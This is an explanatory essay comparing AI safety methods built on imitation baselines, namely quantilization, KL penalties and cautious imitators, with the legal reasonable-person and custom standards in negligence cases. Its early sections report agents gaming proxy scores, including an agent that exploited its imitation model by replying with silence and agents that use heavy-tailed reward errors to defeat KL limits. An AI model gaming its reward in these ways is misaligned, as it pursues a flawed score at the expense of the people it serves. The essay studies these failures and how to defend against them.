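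A quantilizer with the agent's 10 nats would choose from the top 1 in 22,000 human conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one teacher in 22,000 would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model but moved more than 10 nats away from the people whose text the model was trained on.

Empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones with the 10-nat budget, and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, even though the budget per token was smaller. Developers who watch the average KL divergence per token could therefore miss a change that adds a lot of divergence at the start and almost none afterwards.

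The experiment supports only part of the theory. The agent did find a simple behavior, silence, that the imitation model had not ruled out. But silence is simple in itself, so the experiment doesn't show that imitation models usually fail to rule out score-maximizing behavior because "maximize the score" is a short description. The harm was also mild, and the model was much weaker than those available now.

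### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a more cautious one, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. The cautious imitator keeps a set of models of people that are reasonably plausible given the records. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

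Suppose three models of drivers remain plausible.

| | Wait | Pull over | Type at the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Model B | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Model C | 93% | 7% | 0% |
| Cautious imitator | 88% | 7% | 0% |

The probabilities the cautious imitator gives to its possible actions add up to 95%, so it asks for help the other 5% of the time. It never types while driving, because one plausible model gives zero probability to a driver doing so.

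If the set contains the true model of people, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than people do. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of people, and it cannot do anything they never do. For the same reason, a quantilizer that draws from the cautious imitator and treats "ask for help" as one of the options regains its guarantee that it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as people do.

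The imitator asks for help less often over time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that cubing its probability of asking at each step and adding up the results over infinitely many steps gives a finite total. The imitator therefore can't keep asking with a probability of 10% or more indefinitely, though the proof doesn't show when the probability will fall below 10% for good.

Nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a realistic task, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. A small collection of neural networks might stand in for the full set of plausible models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because the collection might miss the model that matters. The method also requires someone to be available to help, and the agent may perform worse than one with fewer restrictions. Nor does it prevent wrong acts that people actually commit, since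 every good model of people will predict them.

### When the proxy score has extreme errors

Even when the imitation is perfect, an agent can also defeat a KL penalty if the proxy score is sometimes wildly wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error and ask how often very large errors occur. Extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one, such as the distribution of wealth.

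Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t². An error above 1,000 then occurs once in a million answers. An agent that produces such answers once in a hundred raises its average score by at least 10 points, while its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.08 nats. If it aims for errors above a million instead, it needs to produce them only once in 100,000 answers to gain at least 10 points, and the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats. The divergence keeps shrinking as the agent aims for larger errors, so no KL limit above zero caps its average score.

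This doesn't work with light tails. If the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), the same gain requires about 10 nats no matter how large an error the agent aims for.

Kwa and colleagues proved that whenever the scores have heavy tails, some agent can get an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the base model. If the true value has light tails, that agent does no better than the base model in true value. If the errors have light tails and are unrelated to the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty keeps improving real results. They concede that errors and true value are probably related in practice, which makes the second result less reassuring.

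Quantilization can have this problem too. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that picks at random among all outcomes scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true value, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value back to where it started, since nearly every outcome that passes does so because of an error. The cap on harm still holds, but lowering q in such a case adds risk for no gain.

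Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models in 2024 and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that would earn unusually high scores from one of the models. An agent that used the best such sequence 1% of the time would have incurred more than 13 nats of KL divergence and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. The problem was therefore theoretical for those reward models, though they warned that future ones might differ.

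### Penalizing the largest change instead of the average

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built on the 2024 result in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a small language model with a reward model's scores, then made the scores artificially heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the answers in the same order but makes the extreme scores far larger. With a KL penalty, the training score generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed.

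They then replaced KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures indexed by a number called the order. At order 1 it equals KL divergence, and higher orders give more weight to actions that the agent has made much more common. At infinite order, only the largest factor by which the agent has raised any action's probability counts. The agent that raised a one-in-a-million action to one in ten is 1.06 nats from the base by KL divergence, 9.2 at order 2 and 11.5 at infinite order. A quantilizer is ln(1/q) nats from its base at every order, provided the cutoff doesn't split an action's probability.

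With orders from 2 to 10, the stronger model's score generally rose and then leveled off. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast in a second experiment, where the agent searched for nonsense sequences that a reward model overrated, so the extreme scores came from real weaknesses in the reward model. Their "gold" score was only the output of another reward model, and in the second experiment they deliberately omitted the question from the target reward model's input. The results show that the failure can be produced under pressure, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training.

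Their guarantee for Rényi penalties covers tails somewhat heavier than exponential, but not tails as heavy as the 1/t² example. Directly capping how many times as common any answer can become covers those as well. With a cap of ten, the average of any score that is never negative can rise at most tenfold. Taking the best of n draws from the base model, the simple stand-in for a quantilizer, has the same advantage.

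Choosing the draw with the highest proxy score can still give worse answers as the number of draws grows. Khalaf and colleagues proved, under assumptions about how the scores behave, that average true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. It may rise at first and then fall, because the top-scoring answer is increasingly one that the proxy overrates. Their method finds the turning point so that a designer can stop there, but it needs some measurements of true quality, which won't capture harm that nobody has thought to measure.

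### Correcting the score

Another approach lowers the proxy score wherever it is uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that if the plausible scores for an answer follow a bell curve with average μ and variance σ², the agent should use μ − σ²/(2β), where β sets the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, an answer with an average score of 5 keeps that score if there is no uncertainty, but drops to 3 if the variance is 4. The cautious imitator applies a similar caution to human conduct.

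Such corrections might make the imitation model less necessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that training with an ordinary reward model went much better with a KL penalty than without one, but that with a reward model trained to be pessimistic, the agent did better without the penalty.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses the problem that a KL penalty works well only if the reference policy is already good. People compare the behavior of a mediocre but safe policy with that of the optimized agent and say which they prefer. The method then corrects the proxy score, mainly by lowering it where it had rewarded the behavior people liked less. On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer human judgments.

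These methods reduce errors that someone can detect, either because models disagree or because a person notices bad behavior. They would not remove a harm that every reward model omits and no judge can see, so a designer who replaces the human baseline with a corrected score loses quantilization's protection against it.

### The user's own policy as the baseline

An imitation model usually describes people in general, but Vanessa Kosoy has proposed using the particular person the AI serves as the baseline. Under Kosoy's Hippocratic principle, an AI should not make things worse, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had handled the matter alone.

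Quantilization offers one way to meet this condition. The base distribution is the user's own policy, and the proxy score is the user's estimate, after a stretch of work, of the project's chance of success. The main danger is that the AI will mislead the user into giving a high estimate. Because of the 1/q cap, a designer would want q to be much larger than the chance that the user would be misled in this way when working alone.

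The system still has to learn the user's policy, and one person leaves far fewer records than a population. Plausible models of that person will make conflicting predictions more often, so a cautious imitator would need to ask for help more often. But the user is usually the right person to ask, and in Kosoy's setting control can pass back and forth between the user and the AI.

Kosoy accepts, as a tradeoff for safety, that keeping to things the user might do limits what the AI can achieve. Even if the policy allows every action, it may make some long sequences so unlikely that the quantilizer will never follow them. In Kosoy's view, quantilizing only proves that a strategy satisfying the principle exists, and an AI that could safely assume its user was roughly rational might find a better one.

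## How the reasonable-person test works

In a negligence case, usually after someone has been hurt, a judge or jury decides how a careful person would have behaved in the same situation and compares the defendant's act with that. The test doesn't require a base distribution or a value of q.

### The parts of a negligence claim

Suppose a driver types a reply at the wheel and hits a cyclist. To win compensation, the cyclist has to show that the driver owed her a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and injured her as a result. Drivers owe care to the people they might hit, so duty is rarely in doubt and the dispute is usually about breach.

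To prove breach, the cyclist's lawyer typically names a precaution the driver didn't take, such as pulling over before replying. The jury then considers whether a careful person in the driver's position would have taken it. That position includes conditions such as rain, darkness and the number of cyclists on the road, as well as what the driver knew or should have noticed. The harm must also be foreseeable. A careful driver would expect that typing might lead to a collision, but not that a quick reply would startle the customer into dropping a vase on her foot.

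The precaution must also be one that would have prevented the harm. If the cyclist swerved in front of the van too late for any driver to stop, the typing did not cause her injury.

The jury normally decides whether there was a breach, and a judge decides it only when reasonable people could not disagree. In cases without a jury, the judge decides everything. Each decision concerns one person in one set of circumstances, and a second jury might see similar facts differently.

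### Menlove's haystack

In the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages that belonged to Vaughan. Badly stacked hay can heat up until it catches fire, and for five weeks people repeatedly warned Menlove of the danger. He had insurance, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He did make a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack burst into flames, which spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed both cottages.

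The trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to use the caution of a prudent man in the circumstances, and the jury found for Vaughan. Menlove asked for a new trial, and his lawyer argued that the jury should have considered whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his judgment, because he should not be held liable for the misfortune of lacking the highest intelligence. The lawyer also objected that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain to serve as a standard.

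The judges thought Menlove's own proposal was the uncertain one. Chief Justice Tindal said individual judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", whereas juries had always been able to say whether someone had taken the care of a prudent man. Since Menlove had been warned for five weeks, Justice Park saw no reason to change the verdict, except perhaps to increase the damages.

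Lawyers call this standard external, or objective. The jury asks what a person of ordinary prudence would have done given the same hay, cottages and warnings, so it does not have to work out whether Menlove was foolish, stubborn or relying on his insurance. The warnings matter because a prudent person would have acted on them. Menlove's poor judgment is no excuse, because the fire was just as dangerous to his neighbors. Courts do adjust the standard in some cases, such as by expecting less of young children and more of people with special skills.

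An external standard is convenient for AI because a court or an engineer can apply it to an act without settling what the system believed or intended. It also exposes a weakness in baselines built from one person's conduct, such as the one in Kosoy's Hippocratic principle. An AI that helped Menlove with his hay and left the stack standing would have satisfied that principle, because Menlove would have left it standing too and thought the risk worth taking. The principle protects the user, so it would not have protected the cottages, which belonged to someone else.

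### Learned Hand's formula

The prudent-man test leaves open how much a careful person would spend to avoid a given risk. The best-known answer comes from a shipping accident in January 1944. The barge *Anna C* lay off a New York pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied outside her. Men from a tug adjusted her lines while moving other barges. The lines failed, all six barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank.

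In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame because the attendant was missing. Judge Learned Hand reviewed the earlier cases and found no general rule about when someone had to be aboard. He suggested that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out the precaution is a breach if

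B < P × L.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attendant costs $20 a day and a barge that breaks loose does $50,000 of damage. On a calm day in an empty harbor, the chance of a breakaway might be 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is then $5, so the owner may leave the barge unattended. In a crowded harbor with a storm coming, the chance might be 1 in 1,000. The expected harm is then $50, so leaving the barge unattended is a breach.

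This calculation assumes that an attendant would prevent all the damage. Economists usually compare the cost of a precaution with the reduction in expected harm. If an attendant would prevent four-fifths of the damage on the dangerous day, the reduction is $40, which still exceeds the $20 cost. A second attendant would cost another $20 and could prevent at most the remaining $10 of expected harm. Under the formula, an owner who hires only one attendant has therefore taken reasonable care, even though others still face $10 a day of expected harm.

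Hand put no numbers into the formula. He pointed to the short January days and the wartime traffic, with crews constantly moving barges in and out. The attendant had been away for twenty-one hours and had made up a story to explain it. Hand held only that, in these circumstances, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours unless there was a good excuse. He left open whether custom might excuse an absence at night.

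The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking but none of the damage from the collision. The court saw no reason to think the men would have listened if the attendant had been aboard and objected to how they adjusted the lines, so his absence mattered only to the sinking.

To apply Hand's formula, someone has to estimate the probability and size of the harm, and the formula can then require more care than most people take. Quantilization is meant for harm that nobody has estimated, but it only limits that harm to a multiple of what people already cause.

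### Objections to weighing costs and benefits

Many scholars, especially in law and economics, define reasonable care by Hand's formula. Tobia (2018) describes several rival views in *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*. For the legal scholar Gregory Keating, care is reasonable when it fairly reconciles the freedom of people who create risks with the freedom of those who might be harmed. The philosopher Arthur Ripstein likewise distinguishes the reasonable person from the rational person, who merely pursues his own ends effectively.

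These views can lead to different conclusions in the haystack case. Vaughan valued the cottages at £500 in his claim. Suppose there was a one in ten chance of a fire and that taking the stack down would have cost Menlove £60. Counting only the cottages, the expected harm is £50, so Menlove would not be negligent under the formula. On a view like Keating's, it also matters that Menlove would keep the £60 while Vaughan bore the risk.

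A defender of the formula can answer that it counts Vaughan's losses in full, and that Vaughan benefits from the same rule when his own activities endanger Menlove. This answer is fairly persuasive for neighbors who endanger each other about equally, but weaker for a delivery firm and a cyclist, because cyclists pose very little risk to vans.

Some burdens are also hard to price. Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and that the attendant must go ashore at times. B could include a dollar value for the attendant's freedom, but choosing that value requires the kind of judgment about fairness that the formula seemed to make unnecessary.

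Ordinary people do not seem to rely much on the formula either. Jaeger (2021) asked 99 people to judge whether someone in each of four accident stories had been negligent. He varied whether 10% or 90% of people usually take the missing precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025), which later repeated the experiment with language models, reports that among Jaeger's participants, skipping a common precaution raised the negligence rating by about 5 points on a 21-point scale. Skipping one that was worth its cost raised it by only 1.1 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to show that people ignore cost altogether, but participants cared more about what others do.

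### Average person or ideal person

Rane treats the reasonable person as more careful than the average one, but legal scholars have argued about this for a long time.

Arguments that reasonable conduct means average conduct usually start with Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1881 that the law considers "what would be blameworthy in the average man". In his view, people who fall below that level must pay for the harm they cause, even if they were born with less ability. Many scholars read Holmes as equating the reasonable with the average, but Tobia thinks this is a misreading because Holmes also wrote about the habits of prudent men.

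Most modern writers reject the idea that the reasonable person is the average person. The legal scholar Peter Westen points out that average people often do things they should have to answer for. In a 2004 case about a seventeen-year-old, Justice Stephen Breyer observed that the statistically average person was "a working, married, 35-year-old white female with a high school degree", a standard nobody would use to judge the teenager. English lawyers used to describe the reasonable person as the man on the Clapham omnibus, an ordinary London bus passenger. Lord Reed of the UK Supreme Court said in 2014 that a party could not prove its case by calling passengers from that bus as witnesses, because the court sets the standard.

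Two of the standard objections to defining "reasonable" as "average" are that the law would then excuse any carelessness that was common enough, and racist conduct wherever racism was common.

Reasonable care is also less than ideal care. An ideally careful boat owner would install every available safety device, but few people think the law requires this. The legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky notes that juries look for the care of a reasonably careful person, which falls short of the highest possible care. Criminal law has a similar middle standard. It can excuse someone who commits a crime because of a threat that a person of "reasonable firmness" could not have resisted. If most people are weak-willed, giving in as easily as they do may not be excused, but the law does not require heroism.

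Tobia therefore argues that reasonableness combines the average and the ideal. One could start with the ideal and relax it toward what people actually manage, start with average conduct and correct its faults, or treat both as evidence. The starting point matters for an AI designer because one who starts with records of average conduct will keep any bad habits that nobody thinks to correct.

### Tobia's experiments

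To find out how ordinary people use the word "reasonable," Tobia ran three experiments with participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online task marketplace. In the first, 48 people gave the reasonable amount for twenty quantities, such as the calories a person eats in a day or the money a person cheats on taxes. He took the questions from an earlier study by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, which had collected other people's estimates of the average and ideal amounts. Using their list kept him from choosing examples that favored his theory.

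In the second experiment, 59 people answered the same questions while imagining they were on a jury. The third used thirteen quantities drawn from legal disputes, such as the number of days someone may take to accept a business contract. Tobia divided 217 people into four groups and asked one for the average amount, one for the ideal, one for the reasonable and one for the legally reasonable.

| Experiment | Reasonable amount fell between average and ideal | Weight of the average | Weight of the ideal |
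|---|---|---|---|
| 1: everyday quantities, "reasonable" | 17 of 20 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| 2: everyday quantities, "legally reasonable" | 18 of 20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3: legal quantities, "reasonable" | 11 of 13 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| 3: legal quantities, "legally reasonable" | 11 of 13 | 0.36 | 0.65 |

The weights come from a statistical model that predicts the reasonable amount from the average and the ideal. About a third of the reasonable amounts would have fallen between the average and the ideal by chance. For the delay before a criminal trial, people put the average at seventeen weeks, the ideal at seven and the legally reasonable delay at ten.

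People weighed the average and the ideal fairly evenly for everyday quantities, but leaned toward the ideal for legal ones. In the third experiment, when the question did not mention the law, the average's contribution was not statistically significant by Tobia's threshold, and a model that used both figures was only about twice as well supported as one that used the ideal alone. In the other comparisons, the model that used both was over a thousand times as well supported.

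The reasonable amounts nearly always fell on the side of the ideal figure nearer the average. Tobia considered whether people might simply be averaging different opinions about the ideal, but that should have put the reasonable amounts on both sides of it.

His results compare group averages, however, so they could look much the same if some people took "reasonable" to mean typical and others took it to mean ideal. Participants in the experiments also gave amounts, whereas a jury has to decide whether someone's conduct was careless.

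Later research mostly supports a middle position. Tobia (2026) concludes in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* that recent studies count against both intuitive cost-benefit analysis and a demanding moral standard, and favor something in between. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Nature of Reasonableness* that reasonableness has a shared core across languages and legal systems, contrary to a common assumption among legal theorists.

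Baumgartner and Kneer used machine learning to study how laypeople use the word "reasonable". They found that people usually use it to evaluate something, and took this as support for the view that reasonableness is about what people ought to do. The finding is also compatible with a mixed view, in which people use the word to express approval but common practice influences how much care they approve of.

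### Can language models predict these judgments?

An engineer applying the reasonable-person test before an agent acts has to predict how people would judge the act, which is different from predicting what people would do. For example, a model that imitates drivers will sometimes type at the wheel, but a good model of jurors should predict that they would condemn it.

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, tested whether language models could make such predictions, in an article first circulated as *The Silicon Reasonable Person*. He repeated three published experiments with models in place of people, because asking a model directly whether some conduct is reasonable might only show that it has memorized legal textbooks. He asked each question in a fresh session so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He ran each experiment in two versions, one with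 no persona and one in which he told the model to play a particular person, such as a 61-year-old woman with a high school education who leaned Democratic.

The first was Jaeger's negligence experiment, which Arbel ran on seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 Chat and Claude Sonnet 4.5, collecting more than 5,500 answers. The table shows how much each change raised the negligence rating on the 21-point scale.

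| Change in the story | People in Jaeger's study | Models with personas | Models without personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people take the precaution, not 10% | 5.0 | 9.7 | 8.5 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | 1.1 | 4.4 | 6.8 |

Like people, the models gave more weight to common practice than to cost. When the models were given personas, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reversed this order. This is some evidence that they had learned more than legal doctrine, since textbooks emphasize costs and benefits. But the models reacted about twice as strongly as people to common practice and four times as strongly to cost. Arbel suggests that they may have learned to weigh cost from legal writing, or that people also weigh it and Jaeger's study was too small to detect this. He proposes repeating the human experiment with more participants.

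Arbel's second experiment concerned consent. In the original study by the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, a customer bought something mainly to earn reward points. People thought a lie about the points mattered more to him than a lie about what the product was, yet they judged that he had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. On each question, seven of eight models showed the same pattern, but the models rated consent much lower overall. When the lie was about the points, they rated consent at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.7 for people.

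In the third, the models judged a hidden $2.99 fee that a salesperson had denied but the fine print allowed. All eight gave their highest ratings to whether courts would enforce the fee, lower ratings to whether the customer had agreed to it, and their lowest to whether it was fair, as laypeople did. Five of the eight were closer overall to laypeople than to respondents with legal training, but that majority could be due to chance.

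Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to people than at measuring how much it matters. He concedes that he could not rule out every leak from the training data. The original studies were already public, so that data might have included their results as well as their questions.

The errors in size would also affect an agent that used such a model to check its own plans. The model's verdicts would depend about twice as much as a human juror's on whether other people usually take a precaution.

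## When common practice excuses conduct and when it does not

Common practice strongly influenced both the people in Jaeger's experiment and the models in Arbel's. Courts also consider it, but they do not treat it as decisive.

Custom is the legal idea closest to a base distribution, because both describe what people do rather than what they should do. But a custom is only the usual way of doing something, while a base distribution also includes rare and foolish behavior. A court also has to decide how much a custom proves about whether conduct was reasonable.

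### The tugs without radios

On March 7, 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* headed north from the Virginia coast, each towing three barges full of coal. Around midnight the next day, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, the only refuge on the way to New York. By noon on March 9 they were in a gale near Atlantic City. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank on March 10, after the crew got off safely.

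Four other tugs had set out the same afternoon with three barges each, and all four had taken shelter at the Breakwater. Three of their masters testified that they had heard the government's twice-daily radio weather forecasts. Two of them admitted that seeing other tugs head for shelter had also influenced them. The masters of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* had their own radios, but one was practically useless and the other was a home-made set that didn't work properly. Both men conceded that they would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the forecasts.

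The owners of the coal and the barges blamed the tugs. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), found nothing wrong with the decision to keep going apart from the lack of working radios, since the barometer was normal and the only worrying sign had been a ring around the moon. The case against the tugs therefore depended on whether they needed the radios. No statute required them, so Coxe turned to custom. One master had testified that 90 percent of coastal tugs carried radios, and Coxe concluded that the practice was almost universal and that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply them.

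On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) found no custom in the same evidence. He wrote that only one company equipped its tugs with radios and that the others left it to their crews. Most tugs had a radio on board, but few owners had supplied it. The trial judge seems to have counted the tugs with radios, and Hand the owners who supplied them. An engineer building a base distribution faces the same problem, because the frequency of an action depends on how the engineer defines the action.

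Hand's reading of the evidence would have cleared the tug owner if custom had been the test, but he held the tugs at fault for lacking a suitable radio. This was fifteen years before he wrote his formula for weighing precautions. Such a radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and a tug pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile could do little once a storm arrived. Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide what is required.

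Lawyers remember the case for that statement, but Hand did not need to go so far, because some tugs already had radios. He thought it enough to say that the people who used them were right and the others "too slack". The barges were also unfit for the voyage, so the tug owner paid only half the value of each lost barge, and the tugs and barges were jointly liable for the lost coal.

### What following or departing from custom proves

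In July 1976, Vincent Trimarco was sliding open the glass door of the bathtub in his New York apartment when it shattered and badly cut him. He and his wife had assumed the door was safety glass, but it was thin ordinary glass. An expert testified that shatterproof glass had been in common use for bathroom enclosures since the early 1950s. The landlord's managing agent agreed that, since at least 1965, landlords who replaced shower glass had customarily used plastic or safety glass. The jury put the damages at $400,000 and reduced them by 40 percent for Trimarco's carelessness. An appeals court then dismissed the case, holding that the landlord had no duty to replace the old glass unless someone had warned him about it.

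Judge Fuchsberg, writing for New York's highest court in *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), gave several reasons to take custom seriously. It reflects the experience of many people, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others a chance to learn about the safer method. The practice need not be universal, but it must be well enough defined that the defendant should have known about it.

A defendant who followed an accepted practice can offer that as evidence of due care, and an injured person can offer a defendant's failure to follow one as evidence of carelessness. The jury still has to decide whether the practice was reasonable. Fuchsberg relied on Holmes, who wrote as a Supreme Court justice in 1903 that "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence", whether or not people usually comply with it. That sentence is hard to reconcile with the view that Holmes's reasonable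 person was simply the average one.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts gives the same rule. Following a custom is evidence that someone was not negligent, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but a jury may find otherwise in either case. The Restatement is a summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors. It does not bind courts, but they often follow it.

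The phrase about increasing risk means that the rule counts a departure from custom against someone only when it makes their conduct riskier. A landlord who installs stronger glass than his competitors departs from custom, but nobody can hold that against him. A quantilizer's cap, however, applies to safe and dangerous actions alike. If one driver in 1,000 switches off their phone before setting out, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose that precaution with a probability of at most 1 in 100.

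Some scholars think Hand gave custom too little weight. Richard Epstein argued in 1992 that courts should generally accept custom when the injured party had a contract with the defendant. A barge owner who wants a tug with a radio can ask for one and pay more, so the usual practice may already reflect what customers think safety is worth. The argument is weaker where customers can't tell what precautions they are buying, as the Trimarcos couldn't tell one kind of glass from another. Epstein did not extend the argument to strangers, and a cyclist has no chance to bargain with a delivery firm over its drivers' phone use.

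### Medicine

Doctors have long been the main exception to Hand's rule. In most American states, a doctor who followed the profession's customary practice was not negligent, and a patient usually needed another doctor to testify that the treatment fell short of it. Judges doubted that jurors could assess medical decisions, and a patient can do badly even after sensible treatment.

The English version comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered serious fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctors had neither given him a relaxant drug nor held him down. Doctors disagreed about whether to use the drug, which carried a small risk of death. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

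A responsible body need not be a majority. In a 1995 case, the Court of Appeal accepted the practice of about eleven spinal specialists in a wider field of more than a thousand surgeons. Unlike a standard based on the average doctor, the *Bolam* test can therefore protect a practice that nearly all doctors avoid, provided that those who follow it are competent and can defend it.

In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, the House of Lords added a requirement that the professional opinion withstand logical analysis, according to Legal Futures' *The evolving standard*. The case concerned a two-year-old boy who suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to come when his breathing deteriorated. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion on this ground only rarely, and they did not do so in that case.

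The courts have since largely stopped deferring to doctors on whether to tell patients about alternative treatments. Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* describes how the UK Supreme Court recognized a patient's right to hear about alternatives in *Montgomery* (2015), then limited it in *McCulloch* (2023) to those the doctor considers reasonable, with the support of a responsible body of medical opinion. Medical opinion therefore still determines which alternatives doctors must mention.

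The best-known American attempt to apply Hand's rule to doctors is *Helling v. Carey*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 1974. Barbara Helling had seen her eye doctors for years before they tested her for glaucoma at age 32. By then she had permanently lost much of her sight. Eye doctors didn't routinely give the pressure test to patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court cited Holmes and *The T.J. Hooper* and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law, since the test was simple, cheap and harmless.

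The court's reasoning is open to doubt. At a hypothetical $5 a test, finding one case would cost $125,000, which may well be worth paying to save someone's sight. But pressure tests also give false alarms, which lead to further tests and perhaps treatment that patients don't need. Doctors may have had better reasons for their custom than the court recognized. Few other courts followed the decision, and Washington's legislature passed a law the next year to restore the professional standard.

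American law has nevertheless moved some way from deferring to custom. The law professor Philip Peters counted about a dozen states by 2000 that had expressly refused to treat medical custom as decisive. In 2024 the American Law Institute approved a new restatement of medical malpractice law, which defines reasonable care as the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers regard as competent. Customary practice remains important evidence, but a jury can find that a common practice has fallen behind competent care, and can draw on medical research to do so. The restatement stops well short of *Helling*, because the jury must still apply the profession's view of competent care and not its own view of which tests are worth giving.

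### When most people break the law

Custom is a much weaker defense when the usual conduct is illegal. In most American states, someone who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent, a rule called negligence per se. The statute must aim to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the victim, and the violation must have caused the injury.

Common practice does not excuse a driver who goes 35 miles an hour on a residential street with a 25 limit and hits a child at a crossing. More than a third of drivers in the AAA Foundation survey admitted to speeding like this, but the jury doesn't get to ask whether a reasonable person might have sped. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a case about a buggy traveling without lights after dark, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that jurors have "no dispensing power" to relax a duty that the legislature has imposed.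 The legislature has decided how much care is enough, and it may have acted because the usual practice was too dangerous.

This rule did not cover Trimarco. New York had passed a law requiring safety glass in bathroom enclosures, but it applied only to glass installed after July 1, 1973. His door was older, so he was not among the people the law protected. The trial judge had let the jury consider the law along with the other evidence, so the high court ordered a new trial, even though it thought the evidence of custom was strong enough to support the verdict.

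The Restatement excuses some violations. A child or a person with a disability may have acted reasonably despite breaking the rule. A driver may have tried sensibly to comply, or may not have known that a tail light had just gone out. A sign may have been confusing. Obeying the law may also have been more dangerous than breaking it. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), a brother and sister were walking along a New York highway on the side the statute forbade, because traffic was much heavier on the other side. A car hit them from behind, and the court refused to treat them as automatically negligent.

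The list does not excuse breaking a law just because everyone else breaks it. A driver who keeps up with traffic going 75 in a 65 zone can argue that slowing down would have been more dangerous, but the number of other speeders matters to that argument only as far as it affects the risk.

States differ in how much weight they give a violation. Some treat it as evidence of negligence and let the jury decide whether the person was negligent. In California, exceeding certain presumptive limits, including the usual 25 miles an hour in residential districts, does not by itself establish negligence, so the injured person has to show that the speed was careless in the circumstances. Even there, negligence depends on whether the speed was safe rather than whether it was normal.

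### AI standards while practice is young

AI developers have had little time to form settled customs, but they have voluntary standards, such as the AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Under the Restatement's general rule, a company could offer its compliance with such a standard as evidence of care, but a jury could still find the company negligent.

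A published standard can matter before most companies follow it. Trimarco's lawyers used bulletins from safety organizations and government agencies to show that the danger of ordinary glass was well known, and lawyers could use AI safety guidance in the same way. Guidance that tells a company to manage its risks without naming a specific test or safeguard is less useful, because it gives a jury little to compare the company's conduct with.

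A company can't rely on the absence of a custom either. If a few developers adopt a cheap and effective check, a court that follows Hand can find that the others did too little. Much may depend on whether the court sees AI developers as manufacturers or as professionals. Clark Hill's *Navigating the AI Revolution* draws this contrast in the building industry, where courts compare architects and engineers with their peers but may hold a manufacturer liable for omitting a feasible safety improvement that its entire industry neglected. The fact that no competitor runs a particular check would therefore be a far better defense for a developer judged as a professional.

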